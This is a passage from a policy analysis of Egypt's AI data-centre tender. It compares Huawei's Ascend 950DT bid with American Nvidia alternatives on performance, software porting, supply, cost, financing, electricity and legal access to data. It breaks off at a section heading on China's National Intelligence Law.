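Egypt should also check the 950DT's memory. In September 2025 Xu promised 144 GB, but both product pages list 96 GB. A B300 has 288 GB, so it can hold a model that would need three 950DTs.

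The difference in energy efficiency is larger still. Huawei's eight-chip server draws up to 14.5 kilowatts and reaches 6.4 PFLOPS in FP8. Nvidia's server with eight B300s draws about 14 kilowatts and reaches 36 PFLOPS, more than five times as much computing for roughly the same power.

### Checking the "few hundred"

Bloomberg's report, as carried by Al-Eqtisadiah, equates 2,008 950DTs with a few hundred of the most powerful Nvidia chips on the market, by the usual standards for training. The specifications support this. In FP8, 2,008 chips at 0.919 PFLOPS each provide 1,845 PFLOPS, about as much as 410 Nvidia B300s at 4.5 PFLOPS each.

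The answer depends on the measure and on whether Huawei supplies 950DTs or 910Bs for the 600 inference chips. The 910B cannot calculate in FP8 or FP4, so the table's rows for those formats use its FP16 speed.

| Measure | B300s equal to 2,008 950DTs | B300s equal to 1,408 950DTs and 600 910Bs |
|---|---|---|
| FP16 speed | 434 | 408 |
| FP8 speed | 410 | 340 |
| FP4 speed | 265 | 203 |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,004 | 824 |

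Huawei's offer is equivalent to a few hundred B300s on every measure of arithmetic speed, but to about 1,000 on memory bandwidth. Bandwidth often matters more than arithmetic speed when a chatbot is writing its answers, so the headline figure of "a few hundred" understates how useful the offer would be for that work.

The comparison also depends on which Nvidia chip is used. In FP8, the Huawei order equals more than 900 of the older H200 chips. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, expects Nvidia's best chip to be about 17.5 times as fast on paper as Huawei's by 2027. At that ratio, Huawei's 2,008 chips would equal about 115 of Nvidia's.

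The 600 chips are meant for inference, where the older 910B is much weaker than the 950DT, even though choosing it reduces the total in the FP16 row by the equivalent of only 26 B300s. A version of Karnak with 70 billion weights takes up 140 GB in FP16. Two 950DTs can hold it and read all of it in 17.5 milliseconds, which limits the speed for a single user to 57 tokens per second. Two 910Bs have only 128 GB, so engineers would probably use four, which could manage 46 tokens per second. Egypt could run 300 copies of the model on 950DTs, but only 150 on 910Bs.

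Engineers could shrink the model by converting its weights to 8-bit whole numbers, which the 910B does support, but they would then have to check that the answers were still good enough. Unless Huawei offers a large discount for the 910B, Egypt should insist on the newer chip.

### Why real output is lower

No cluster sustains its theoretical peak speed. Chips wait for data from memory or other chips, and when one fails, the operator may have to restart the job from a saved copy. Even well-tuned Nvidia clusters often reach only about 40% of that speed when training large language models.

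Ascend chips have probably lost more than that. *China's AI Chip Deficit* (McGuire, 2025) reports that DeepSeek researchers found the 910C performed 60% as well as Nvidia's H100. Its specifications implied 79%, so it delivered about a quarter less of its rated speed than the H100 did. If the same were true of the 950DT, the Egyptian order would equal about 310 B300s in FP8 instead of 410. This is only a rough guide, because the 950DT is a different chip and Huawei has since improved its software. McGuire wrote the analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, to argue for keeping export controls on China.

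The network is another reason for the gap. Nvidia connects 72 chips in one rack so that they can all send data at full speed at once. Huawei links far more chips, but in layers, with 64 chips in a rack and 16 racks in a group of 1,024. Epoch AI points out that data travelling between distant chips passes through shared connections, which can become congested. The software must therefore assign work so that the chips that exchange the most data are near each other.

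The Egyptian design calls for 1,408 chips, more than one group can hold. Huawei's product page lists a maximum of 1,024 per group, although in 2025 Xu promised groups of up to 8,192 by the end of 2026. A training run on the whole cluster would have to span more than one group. The ministry might do better to train on 1,024 chips and use the other 384 for experiments.

Huawei's cloud service for the 950 series is designed to keep a training run going for 40 days and to recover from a fault within 10 minutes, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). These figures come from Huawei and describe a service run by its own engineers, so Egypt would need to see the same results from machines in Cairo.

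### What Egypt could do with this many chips

If the 1,408 training chips reach 30% of their peak FP16 speed, a figure that allows for less mature software, they would together perform about 205 PFLOPS. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, and dividing each job's total operations by this speed gives the time it needs.

| Job | Time on the training cloud |
|---|---|
| Retrain a 70-billion-weight model such as Karnak on 100 billion tokens of new text | 2.4 days |
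| Train a 10-billion-weight model from scratch on a trillion tokens | 3.4 days |
| Train a 70-billion-weight model from scratch on 15 trillion tokens | About a year |

Egypt could easily do the first two jobs. Real projects take longer than the times in the table because developers make many trial runs before the final one, but a team could still retrain Karnak several times a year and share the cluster with universities. The third job is possible in theory, but by the time it finished, the model would probably be worse than one Egypt could download for free.

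The inference chips could also analyse video, which matters because Huawei's offer includes recognition software. Suppose a program uses 250 billion operations to examine one frame and examines 10 frames per second from each camera, or 2.5 trillion operations per second per camera. A 950DT in an air-cooled server, working at a tenth of its FP16 speed, could process video from 17 cameras, so 600 chips could handle about 10,000. Better software could raise that number considerably. Cairo would also need equipment to decode and store the video.

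Egypt's training cloud would be too small to train frontier models, the most capable kind. It would equal about 690 H200s in FP16. The largest AI data centre operating in December 2025, xAI's Colossus in Memphis, had the equivalent of about 275,000, according to McGuire. Even if both used their chips equally well, Egypt's cloud would need more than a year to do what Colossus could do in a day. McGuire also says the computing needed for a frontier model has grown about fourfold each year since 2018, so the gap is probably larger now.

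American chips would not change this unless Egypt bought many more of them. 400 B300s would have the same limits, though they would need less space and electricity.

### Moving software between CUDA and CANN

The work of moving a program from Nvidia's CUDA to Huawei's CANN depends on how the developers wrote it. If they used only standard PyTorch functions, engineers can install Huawei's add-on, direct the program to the Ascend chips and run it. If they wrote custom code to make a step faster on Nvidia chips, engineers have to find a replacement in Huawei's library or write their own. They also need to replace the software that passes data between chips, compare the program's answers with the original's, and look for whatever is slowing it down.

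The last step can take the longest. A program may give correct answers on Ascend and still run at a fraction of the possible speed. Epoch AI notes that the choice of inference software can change performance more than tenfold on the same hardware.

DeepSeek's experience is the best evidence that training on Ascend is hard. Epoch AI reports that the company tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Few companies have better engineers for this work than DeepSeek, and an Egyptian ministry would have far fewer engineers of that calibre.

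DeepSeek has since planned a cluster of at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, but intends to use them only for inference, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). The Egyptian bid, by contrast, puts 70% of the chips in a training cloud. Egypt's training jobs would be much easier than DeepSeek's, because retraining an existing model needs fewer chips for less time, but the training cloud is still the part of the bid that most needs a test.

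Some evidence also favours Huawei. iFlytek, its partner in the bid, has trained its own Spark language models on Ascend chips and could bring that experience to Cairo. Xu acknowledged in 2025 that customers had raised many issues with Ascend, and said Huawei would make most of CANN open source by the end of that year, which would let outside engineers read the code and fix some faults themselves. He also said the 950 series' new design makes it easier to program. Huawei says the 950 system can train large models without extra cluster-level adaptation, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026).

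Epoch AI still puts CANN years behind CUDA, but sees a way for it to catch up. Chinese developers are short of chips, so they have a strong reason to get the most out of Ascend and tell Huawei what goes wrong. If Egypt bought Ascend, it would benefit from the resulting improvements, but it would get less help with problems that Chinese companies don't have, such as faults in software for Egyptian Arabic.

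If Egypt accepted 910Bs for inference, its engineers would also have to support two generations of Ascend. They would have to convert models trained in FP8 on the newer chips before running them on the 910Bs.

AMD's ROCm software works much like CUDA, and AMD provides tools that translate much of the CUDA code automatically. Engineers still have to test and tune the translated code, but they would probably have less to rewrite than with Huawei's CANN.

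### Huawei's ability to deliver

The 950DT was not yet on general sale when Huawei made its bid. Xu had scheduled it for the last quarter of 2026, and Huawei met that schedule. In September, Huawei and China Telecom started up a cluster in Shanghai with room for 1,024 of the chips, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026). Huawei's 950-series cloud service opened to Chinese customers on 30 September and to overseas customers on 30 November. Egypt would therefore be buying a chip that is already in use, which was less certain in August.

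Production is tight, mainly because of memory. The 950DT needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips. US controls have cut Huawei off from the leading foreign suppliers, and Chinese factories are only beginning to make HBM in quantity. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, of which only 320,000 will be 950DTs.

The Egyptian order would take about 0.6% of those. DeepSeek's cluster alone would take half, and TechNode reports that the cluster's schedule depends on how many chips Huawei can make. Other Chinese buyers are also competing for the chips. Xu has said that Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026).

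Huawei could easily find 2,008 chips for Egypt if it wanted to, and a first export customer may matter more to it than delivering to DeepSeek slightly sooner. But the Chinese government might ask Huawei to supply domestic developers first, which would make a penalty for late delivery even more important.

Supply should improve during 2027, when Egypt would need most of its chips. Epoch AI cites a forecast that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, will nearly double its HBM capacity that year. But it takes about five months from the start of memory production to a finished Ascend chip, and other Chinese chip designers also want some of that memory.

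Epoch AI's estimate assumes that a quarter of the 950DTs made in 2026 contain smuggled high-bandwidth memory. If that is right, some of Egypt's chips could contain parts obtained in breach of US export rules, which would add to the buyer's legal risk. Egypt could ask Huawei to document where the memory came from, though Huawei might refuse.

Estimates of Huawei's output also vary widely. McGuire's middle estimate for 2025 is 400,000 chips, and his deliberately high one is 800,000, which is also Epoch AI's estimate. Even 400,000 chips is about 200 times the Egyptian order.

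Huawei plans to launch a better chip, the Ascend 960DT, in the first quarter of 2027, according to a Reuters report carried by Dunya News, *China's Huawei to launch two new AI chips in 2027* (2026). In his 2025 roadmap, Xu had promised the 960 series for the end of 2027, with twice the computing power and memory bandwidth of the 950. If Egypt signed in January 2027 and the build took 12 months, its centre would open with 950DTs when the 960DT had already been on sale for most of a year. Egypt could ask for 960DTs in the later deliveries, or for a lower price. It should also get its spare 950DTs early, in case Huawei moves its limited memory supply to the new chip.

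### Huawei's earlier attempts to sell abroad

None of Huawei's 2025 offers in the Gulf and Southeast Asia led to a known sale, at least partly because the company was short of its better chip. At the end of that year, McGuire found no evidence that any Chinese company owned and operated a data centre outside China with a large cluster of AI chips.

The offers continued in 2026. In September, The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) named Malaysia and Egypt as markets Huawei was exploring. *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* (Stan, 2026) reported that Malaysia was by then considering Huawei chips for a $494 million sovereign AI project, despite the American warning about them. Malaysia had backed away from its first Huawei plan the year before, so its renewed interest suggests that American pressure delayed the idea but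 did not end it.

Huawei can also serve foreign customers without exporting chips. In November a cluster of 950DTs opened in Shantou, on China's southern coast, beside a landing station for submarine cables. The cluster cost 1 billion yuan (about $150 million). Foreign users send their data to the cluster, which runs the AI models in China and returns the results, ServerNews reports. This would not meet Egypt's aim of keeping government data in the country, and it does not show that Huawei can install and maintain a cluster abroad.

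Egypt could still use Huawei's overseas cloud service for a trial. The ministry could rent 950-series chips for a few weeks, retrain Karnak on public Arabic text and measure the speed. It would then have its own figures for the chip without waiting for another government to buy first.

### Delays on the American side

An American supplier would need about 400 B300s, or 50 eight-chip servers, to match Huawei's offer in FP8. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, so the order would be about one chip in every 14,000. But Nvidia's output is largely committed already. McGuire wrote at the end of 2025 that the company could barely keep up with demand in the United States alone. A small buyer usually gets its servers through a manufacturer such as Dell or Supermicro and waits behind customers that order tens of thousands of chips. The State Department could ask Nvidia to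 move Egypt up the queue, and such a small order would be little burden on the company.

American makers are also short of memory. Epoch AI reports that Nvidia uses about half of the world's HBM, yet is reducing the memory in its 2027 flagship chip because of high prices and limited supply. The racks for that chip have reportedly been delayed to 2028. AMD has introduced a version of its MI450X with less memory, according to a headline in ServerNews. Egypt could avoid some of these problems by ordering B300s or H200s, which manufacturers already know how to build in quantity, but it might pay more than it would have a year earlier. Delivery could still be late, as it was by nine months for Cassava in South Africa.

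Getting the export licence could take longer than getting the hardware. The UAE and the United States announced their agreement on AI chips in May 2025, but the Commerce Department did not authorise G42's purchase until November. G42's order was politically sensitive and far bigger than Egypt's, so a licence for Egypt's 400 chips could come sooner. But the UAE had the president's personal support, and Egypt's request would include military users.

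If a licence took six months, an American supplier that built during the review could still finish in about 12 months, the same as Huawei. But Huawei has already submitted its plan, while an American consortium would first have to agree on who supplies what and make Egypt an offer.

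## Cost, financing and electricity

By 5 December 2026, neither Huawei nor any American company had published a price for the Egyptian tender. Based on chip prices and construction costs elsewhere, the centres Huawei proposed would cost roughly $146 million to build and $195 million over their first five years. Egypt could pay that without a foreign loan, and the centres would use very little of its electricity. Credit and electricity supply matter far more for the plans for 200 MW and 1 GW of capacity.

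### The price of Huawei's system

The chips would be the largest expense. On 10 September 2026, Reuters reported that Huawei had raised its indicated price for the Ascend 950DT to more than 250,000 yuan ($37,255) per chip. Two people familiar with the matter said this was 20% to 50% more than Huawei had quoted two months earlier. The main cause was the shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese chipmakers often buy on the grey market for several times the usual price. At the new price, 2,008 chips would cost about $75 million.

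Huawei probably prepared its bid before or during this increase. At the July quotes, the same chips would have cost $50 million to $62 million, so Egypt should find out how long the bid price remains valid. Epoch AI assumed only $20,000 per chip but noted that no authoritative price existed. Huawei might charge Egypt less than a Chinese customer to win its first foreign sale, or more to cover shipping and support.

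Reuters does not give a price for the older 910B, but the 910C is in effect two 910Bs and costs about $16,400, so a 910B might cost $8,200. If Egypt accepted 910Bs for all 600 inference chips, it would save about $17 million but could run only half as many copies of Karnak.

The building's cost depends mainly on how much power the machines need. Huawei's eight-chip server draws up to 14.5 kW, so 251 servers would draw up to 3.6 MW. If networking and storage add 10%, the equipment would need 4 MW. Cooling and electrical losses might add another 40% in Egypt's climate, for a total of 5.6 MW.

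The table gives a low, middle and high estimate in millions of dollars, with rounded figures.

| Item | Assumptions (low / middle / high) | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | $20,000 / $37,255 / $45,000 each | 40 | 75 | 90 |
| Rest of the servers | $50,000 / $80,000 / $114,000 per eight chips | 13 | 20 | 29 |
| Network between servers, and storage | 10% / 15% / 20% of the chip cost | 4 | 11 | 18 |
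| Building, cooling and power equipment | $7m / $10m / $14m per MW of equipment | 28 | 40 | 56 |
| Cost to build | | 85 | 146 | 193 |
| Electricity for five years | Average of 3 / 4.2 / 5.6 MW at 5 / 7 / 10 cents per kilowatt-hour | 7 | 13 | 25 |
| Staff for five years | 40 people at $30,000 / $45,000 / $60,000 a year | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| Support and spares for five years | 3% / 5% / 8% of the equipment cost per year | 9 | 27 | 55 |
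| Five-year total | | 106 | 195 | 284 |

The server figures come from *Data Center GPU Prices* (Laurent, 2026), which quotes one vendor's breakdown of a $370,000 server with eight Nvidia H200s. Huawei's servers may cost more or less. The highest building cost is Epoch AI's estimate for the largest American AI data centres. The lowest matches the $5 million per megawatt announced for Africa Data Centres Egypt, adjusted for cooling. Huawei's training racks may also need liquid cooling, for which Epoch AI adds 7% to 10% to construction costs. The assumptions about staff, support and the network are rough guesses. The table leaves out taxes, iFlytek's software and the cameras that a surveillance system would need.

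The chip price affects the total most. Raising it from $20,000 to $45,000, with everything else at the middle estimate, adds $72 million over five years, partly because network and support costs rise with it. Varying the other costs in the same way changes the total by $28 million for the building, $27 million for support, $18 million for electricity and $6 million for staff. Egypt could therefore save more by negotiating over chips and support than by finding cheaper electricity.

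Estimates for much larger data centres suggest that the result is about right. Epoch AI puts the typical cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, or $176 million for 4 MW. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports estimates of $35 billion per gigawatt from the brokerage Bernstein and $50 billion to $60 billion from Nvidia, or $140 million and $200 million to $240 million for 4 MW. All three estimates are for Nvidia systems, so they are of little use for pricing Ascend chips.

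### The price of an American system

Nvidia does not publish list prices for its data-centre chips either. Laurent's compilation lists a server with eight B300s at $300,000 to $350,000, which is probably too low because it lists a server with the older B200 at $400,000 to $500,000. At $500,000 each, the 50 servers needed to match Huawei's offer in FP8 speed would cost $25 million. Six complete racks with 72 chips each would cost $30 million, based on the $5 million per rack that Laurent cites from purchase orders.

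Huawei's chips and servers would cost $95 million on the middle estimate, nearly four times as much as the American servers, for the same arithmetic speed. Memory bandwidth is a fairer measure for inference. Matching Huawei's bandwidth would take about 1,000 B300s, costing $63 million. Huawei would have to cut its price by about a third to compete on bandwidth, and by nearly three quarters to compete on arithmetic speed.

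Epoch AI found that Huawei's 950DT and Nvidia's B300 might offer the same bandwidth per dollar, but only because it assumed that a 950DT costs $20,000. At the 950DT price that Reuters reported, the B300 offers nearly twice as much bandwidth per dollar. If that price is right, Mohamed Azzam's description of Huawei's processors as cheaper than Nvidia's is also out of date, since a B300 costs about $40,000.

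A real American bid could cost more than this, because a supplier might charge such a small customer extra for getting a licence. Newer hardware is also more expensive. Tom's Hardware's *Price of Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 racks skyrockets* lists a rack of Nvidia's next generation at up to $8.8 million. Still, the American system would have a clear advantage at market prices, so Huawei would need a subsidy, a special discount or cheap credit to win on cost.

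### Egypt's debt and foreign currency

Egypt's government collects most of its revenue in pounds but would have to pay for either system in dollars or yuan, so the exchange rate can matter more than a discount. A dollar cost about 16 pounds at the start of 2022 and about 47 in late 2025. At those rates, the cost of a $146 million project would have risen from 2.3 billion pounds to 6.9 billion.

The Suez Canal is one of Egypt's main sources of foreign currency. It earned about $10 billion in 2023, before attacks in the Red Sea drove many ships around Africa. TheCUBE Research puts the canal's current revenue at about $4.67 billion. Egypt has also relied on an $8 billion IMF programme, which began at $3 billion in 2022 and grew in March 2024, when the government let the pound fall. The programme ends in December 2026, so Egypt must either agree a new one or depend more on investors and friendly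 governments.

Egypt could pay for the project from its own funds if the government made it a priority. The middle estimate of $146 million is less than 0.1% of Egypt's external debt of more than $165 billion, and about 0.3% of the central bank's foreign reserves, which passed $50 billion in late 2025. The communications ministry would still have to compete for money with railways, hospitals and fuel imports. TheCUBE Research calls finance the decisive issue and argues that an American bid in dollars cannot compete without a cheap loan, but this is too strong for an order of this size.

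TheCUBE Research also writes that Huawei's offer is in a currency Egypt can obtain, but other accounts of the bid do not mention a currency.

Credit could still make an expensive bid look affordable. Suppose Egypt borrowed the $146 million for five years at 9%, close to what it paid on some dollar bonds in early 2025. It would pay $37.5 million a year. A 15-year loan at 2% would cut that to $11.4 million. At a 9% discount rate, the payments on the 15-year loan are worth $92 million today, so that loan would be worth as much to Egypt as a 37% price cut.

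With the longer loan, Egypt would still be paying for the chips long after they were obsolete. If it replaced them after five years, it would owe ten more years of payments on the old system while paying for a new one. A sensible contract would use a long loan only for the building and power equipment, which last much longer, and a shorter one for the chips.

### The currency swap and Chinese loans

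In a currency swap, two central banks exchange their currencies and agree to reverse the exchange later. Egypt's central bank can obtain yuan in return for pounds and sell the yuan to Egyptian importers, who then need fewer dollars to pay Chinese suppliers. The swap is a short-term loan, because the central bank must later return the yuan, usually with interest.

China and Egypt first agreed a currency swap of 18 billion yuan in 2016, and theCUBE Research reports that Cairo has since doubled its line. If the line doubled from that sum, Egypt could draw up to 36 billion yuan, or about $5.4 billion. The 2,008 chips would cost 502 million yuan at the September price, about 1.4% of that limit. However, the swap would only help with the payment to Huawei, and Egypt would still have to earn or buy the yuan to reverse the exchange.

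A Chinese export loan would give Egypt more time to pay. Typically, the Export-Import Bank of China or the China Development Bank lends to the foreign buyer and pays the Chinese supplier directly, and the buyer repays the bank over many years. The cheapest government loans have often carried interest of about 2% over 15 to 20 years, on condition that much of the equipment comes from China. There is no public evidence that either bank has offered to finance the Egyptian tender.

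### The claim that credit lets Huawei charge 30% less

TheCUBE Research links such loans to a claim, from a December 2019 Wall Street Journal investigation, that Huawei could undercut its rivals by around 30%. The newspaper estimated that Huawei had access to as much as $75 billion in Chinese state support, made up of about $46 billion in loans and credit lines, $25 billion in tax savings, and smaller sums in grants and cheap land. More than $30 billion of the credit lines were for Huawei's customers.

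According to theCUBE Research, analysts attributed the 30% advantage to those customer credit lines. The original article, citing analysts and customers, linked it to state support as a whole, so tax breaks and other help might account for part of it. The 30% figure did not come from a systematic comparison of bids.

Huawei rejected the investigation the day after it appeared, calling its reasoning poor and its information false. The company said its relationship with the Chinese government was no different from that of other private companies in China, and that government research grants had been less than 0.3% of its revenue over the previous ten years. Its reply addressed the grants but not the loans to customers, which do not appear in Huawei's accounts as subsidies.

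The loan calculation above shows that a 30% advantage is possible, since a 15-year loan at 2% is worth more than that to a borrower who would otherwise pay 9%. But the claim concerns telecom equipment sold over roughly two decades, when Huawei could expand production to meet demand. Its AI chips, however, are scarce, their prices have just risen sharply, and customers in China will buy all it can make. Chinese lending to African governments is also far below its 2016 peak. The 30% figure is therefore a reason to ask how any low bid is financed, but it is not a forecast of Huawei's price in Egypt.

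Even a 30% discount would cut the price of Huawei's chips and servers only from $95 million to about $66 million. At that price, Huawei's system would cost roughly the same as the American one per unit of memory bandwidth, but far more per unit of arithmetic speed.

### American loans

The Export-Import Bank of the United States (EXIM) is one of two US lenders that could support a rival bid. It lends to foreign buyers of American goods or guarantees loans from commercial banks. Its programme for competing with China, created in 2019, covers AI. The buyer normally pays at least 15% in advance. EXIM follows international rules on minimum interest rates that China has not signed up to, but EXIM can seek to match a Chinese offer.

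The planned uses of the Egyptian centres would probably make EXIM financing difficult. US law generally bars the bank from financing military equipment, with an exception for non-lethal goods whose main purpose is civilian. A centre for Karnak and the civil registry might qualify, but one designed for the armed forces might not. Egypt could get around this by splitting the order and paying for the military part itself. The bank's 2019 authorisation also runs only until 31 December 2026, so any later loan would require Congress to have renewed it.

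The second lender, the US International Development Finance Corporation (DFC), mainly supports private projects, so it is a good match for the Vodafone-Cassava-Elsewedy project but a poor one for a state tender. The DFC has committed up to $300 million to Africa Data Centres, a Cassava company. If it also backed the Egyptian venture, ministries could rent Nvidia chips without the government borrowing. They would still pay monthly rent, which the operator might set in dollars.

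The Next Web reported that the State Department would not say whether federal money was available for Egypt, but an American bid could compete without matching a 2% loan. Borrowing $30 million for American racks at 9% over five years would cost $7.7 million a year, less than the $11.4 million a year for Huawei's whole project on the cheapest Chinese terms. The American figure excludes the building, but a centre needing about 1 MW would require a much smaller one.

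### Financing the larger data centres

The private projects are too large for their owners to finance without lenders or customers. At the typical cost given by Epoch AI, the $1 billion planned for Africa Data Centres Egypt would pay for about 23 MW of server capacity, including the chips. The buildings and power equipment alone for the full 200 MW would cost about $2 billion at American prices, though construction may be cheaper in Egypt. Filling the centre with Nvidia hardware would cost several billion dollars more.

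The same estimate suggests that the $750 million project in the New Administrative Capital could have about 17 MW of server power if the budget includes AI chips. XOL Africa describes the project as a high-performance computing facility, which makes it more likely that at least some of the money is for machines.

Fully equipping the ministry's target of 1 GW of server capacity would cost $35 billion to $44 billion, equal to between a fifth and a quarter of Egypt's external debt. The government cannot borrow on that scale for data centres, so foreign companies would have to provide most of the money, and they would invest only if they had customers. For these plans, theCUBE Research is right that finance will probably decide what gets built.

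### Blackouts and gas supply

Egypt's recent power cuts resulted from a shortage of fuel, not of power stations. The country has about 60 GW of generating capacity, and demand peaked at about 40 GW in summer 2025. But gas produces roughly four fifths of its electricity, and domestic gas output fell by about 40% between 2021 and 2025. In July 2023 the government began cutting power to each area in turn, usually for one or two hours a day. The cuts reached three hours in June 2024 and stopped that July, after Egypt bought cargoes of liquefied natural gas (LNG).

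Gas imports prevented a return to routine power cuts in the summer of 2025, but they left Egypt's supply dependent on events abroad. Israel halted its pipeline exports to Egypt during its war with Iran that June, and Egypt had to cut gas to some factories. The later disruption in the Strait of Hormuz, through which Qatar ships its LNG, put Egypt's imports at risk again. LNG is also expensive and must be paid for in dollars. In December 2025 Israel approved a $35 billion agreement to supply Egypt with gas until 2040, which should help if the pipelines stay open.

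Williams considers electricity the main risk for the September project. The size of that risk depends on how much of the planned capacity Egypt builds. The table assumes that each centre runs at full load all year and that national generation is about 220,000 gigawatt-hours (GWh).

| Project | Power | Yearly use | Share of national generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's proposed centres | 5.6 MW | 49 GWh | 0.02% |
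| Africa Data Centres Egypt, first phase | 20 MW | 175 GWh | 0.08% |
| Africa Data Centres Egypt, final size | 200 MW | 1,752 GWh | 0.8% |
| Communications ministry's target | 1,000 MW | 8,760 GWh | 4% |

The figure for Huawei is probably too high, because it is based on the servers' maximum draw. TrendForce, a market research firm, cites 600 watts for a card with the related 950PR chip. At that rate, 2,008 cards would draw 1.2 MW, not counting the rest of the servers, the network and cooling. The 950DT has faster memory and may need more power. A reasonable guess for the whole site is an average of 3 to 4 MW.

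Egypt could supply a site of that size during a fuel shortage by exempting it from power cuts, or the operator could use diesel generators. Running 5.6 MW through a three-hour cut would take about 4,500 litres of diesel, and the centre would need batteries to keep the machines on while the generators started. At 200 MW, the same cut would take more than 160,000 litres, which the operator would have to truck in every day for as long as the cuts lasted.

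### Tariffs and new power plants

Large Egyptian businesses paid roughly five US cents per kilowatt-hour after the government raised electricity tariffs in 2024. If a data centre's extra demand led Egypt to import more LNG at $12 per million British thermal units, the fuel alone would cost about eight cents per kilowatt-hour in a power station that turned half of the gas's energy into electricity. The state would lose money on every unit it sold at the 2024 tariff. For a 200 MW centre at full load, the gas would cost about $143 million a year, nearly all of it in foreign currency.

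Data centres that serve foreign customers can afford to pay the full cost of their electricity. Including its share of networking and cooling, a B300 uses about 2.7 kilowatts, which costs about 22 cents an hour at eight cents per kilowatt-hour. Laurent reports rental prices for that chip from $3.02 an hour. Egypt therefore does not need to subsidise power to attract companies that export computing, and it could require them to pay for it in dollars.

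New plants will reduce the need for gas. The 1.1 GW Obelisk solar project in southern Egypt should generate more electricity in a year than a 200 MW data centre uses. But the data centre also runs at night, and the 200 megawatt-hours of batteries planned for Obelisk would power it for only one hour. The 4.8 GW nuclear plant under construction at El Dabaa is better suited to constant demand, but its first reactor is due in 2028 at the earliest.

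Connecting a data centre to the grid could take longer than securing its power supply. Huawei's centres could probably use an existing local network, while a 200 MW site needs its own high-voltage lines and substations. Williams warns that such work often delays data centres. TheCUBE Research attributes the failure of Microsoft's Kenyan project in May to insufficient power infrastructure. It advises governments to require each bidder to submit a written power plan that names who must provide the capacity. Egypt should also require a date for providing that capacity and link the start of payments to it, so that it does not pay for chips before it can switch them on.

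## Who could reach the data and what the systems could be used for

Storing government data in Egypt would not by itself stop a foreign supplier or government from reaching it. Access also depends on who runs the machines and who holds the encryption keys, and neither Huawei nor any American company has published terms on this. Egyptian law would also do little to limit how the police, army and intelligence service used the system, because the data protection law exempts the data they hold.

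### Five questions about control

Mohamed Magdy, a cybersecurity consultant, told Alhurra that keeping servers inside Egypt does not guarantee local control of software, encryption keys or updates. Mohamed Azzam said Egypt would need access to all of these for real national control. Egyptian officials could settle most of this in the contract. Little is public so far, as the table shows.

| Question | Huawei bid | American offer |
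|---|---|---|
| Where would the data sit? | In Egypt; site not public | Unknown |
| Who would hold the encryption keys and administrator accounts? | Unknown | Unknown |
| Who would install updates? | Unknown; Huawei and iFlytek would write them | Unknown; the American suppliers would write them |
| Who would own the models? | Unknown for iFlytek's recognition models | Unknown |
| Which foreign law would bind the supplier? | Chinese law | US law |

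If stored data is encrypted and Egyptian staff keep the decryption keys on a separate device, a contractor who copies the disks cannot read the data. But the machines normally have to decrypt data before they can train a model on it, and anyone with an administrator account can usually read it at that point. Egypt therefore needs to control the accounts as well as the keys. Recent Nvidia chips offer "confidential computing", a mode designed to hide data even from the machine's administrator. Egypt should ask Huawei whether the 950DT has an equivalent.

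Updates give the supplier another way into the systems. The supplier's digital signature on each update proves where the file came from, but not that it is harmless. Egyptian staff could carry the file into a network with no internet connection, try it on a few machines and watch for unexpected traffic before installing it everywhere. But security fixes would then arrive later, and the supplier's engineers could not diagnose faults from abroad. Egypt might need their help often with a chip as new as the 950DT.

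Egypt could keep control of Karnak on either supplier's chips, because its own ministry made the model. Keeping control of the recognition models would be harder. If iFlytek retrained them on Egyptian faces and took a copy abroad, the copy could contain information about those people even if no photograph left Egypt. The contract should forbid this and let Egypt keep using the models if it changes supplier.

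### What the CLOUD Act allows

The US Congress passed the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act, or CLOUD Act, in March 2018. Microsoft had challenged American investigators' warrant for emails it stored in Ireland, arguing that the warrant did not reach data abroad. The law settled the question against Microsoft. Providers must now disclose data within their "possession, custody, or control" whether it is inside or outside the United States, as Bitkower and Orpett explain.

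To read someone's messages, investigators need a warrant from a US judge, who must find probable cause to believe the messages contain evidence of a crime, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cross-Border Data Sharing Under the CLOUD Act*. The provider must comply with the warrant or challenge it in court. Investigators can get some other records, such as a customer's name and address, without a full warrant.

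The act applies to companies that provide communication, storage or computing services, so Nvidia would not have to produce Egyptian files merely because its chips had processed them. The act does not give investigators a general right to search foreign data centres, and it does not require a provider to break encryption for which it has no key.

Whether US authorities could reach the data would depend on who ran the machines. If the ministry owned them and employed the administrators, no American provider would normally control the data. If Microsoft ran them as a cloud service, a US warrant could reach data in Cairo. The position would be less clear if an American company only did maintenance, because it would depend on whether the company had "possession, custody or control" of the data. *Defining the Scope of Possession Custody or Control* (Hemmings and colleagues, 2020) examines what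 that phrase covers. In other kinds of cases, some US courts have asked whether a company has a legal right to the data, and others whether it can obtain them in practice. A maintenance firm with a permanent administrator account would be more likely to have to hand over data under the practical test.

Daskal's *Unpacking the CLOUD Act* describes the act's other part, which deals with foreign governments' access to data held by American companies in the United States. Governments that sign an agreement with Washington can request such data directly from the companies. The act also gives providers a specific right to challenge a US warrant that conflicts with the law of one of these countries. Britain and Australia have agreements, but Egypt does not, so an American company holding Egyptian data would have to rely on US courts' general willingness to consider foreign law when challenging a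 warrant.

American intelligence agencies can also use Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which is separate from the CLOUD Act, to target foreigners abroad and compel communication providers to help. A court approves the programme's annual rules but not each target. Congress renewed the section for two years in 2024, so Egypt would need to check the version in force when it signs. For a foreign ministry's data, this surveillance is probably a bigger worry than a criminal warrant.

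### What China's National Intelligence Law allows

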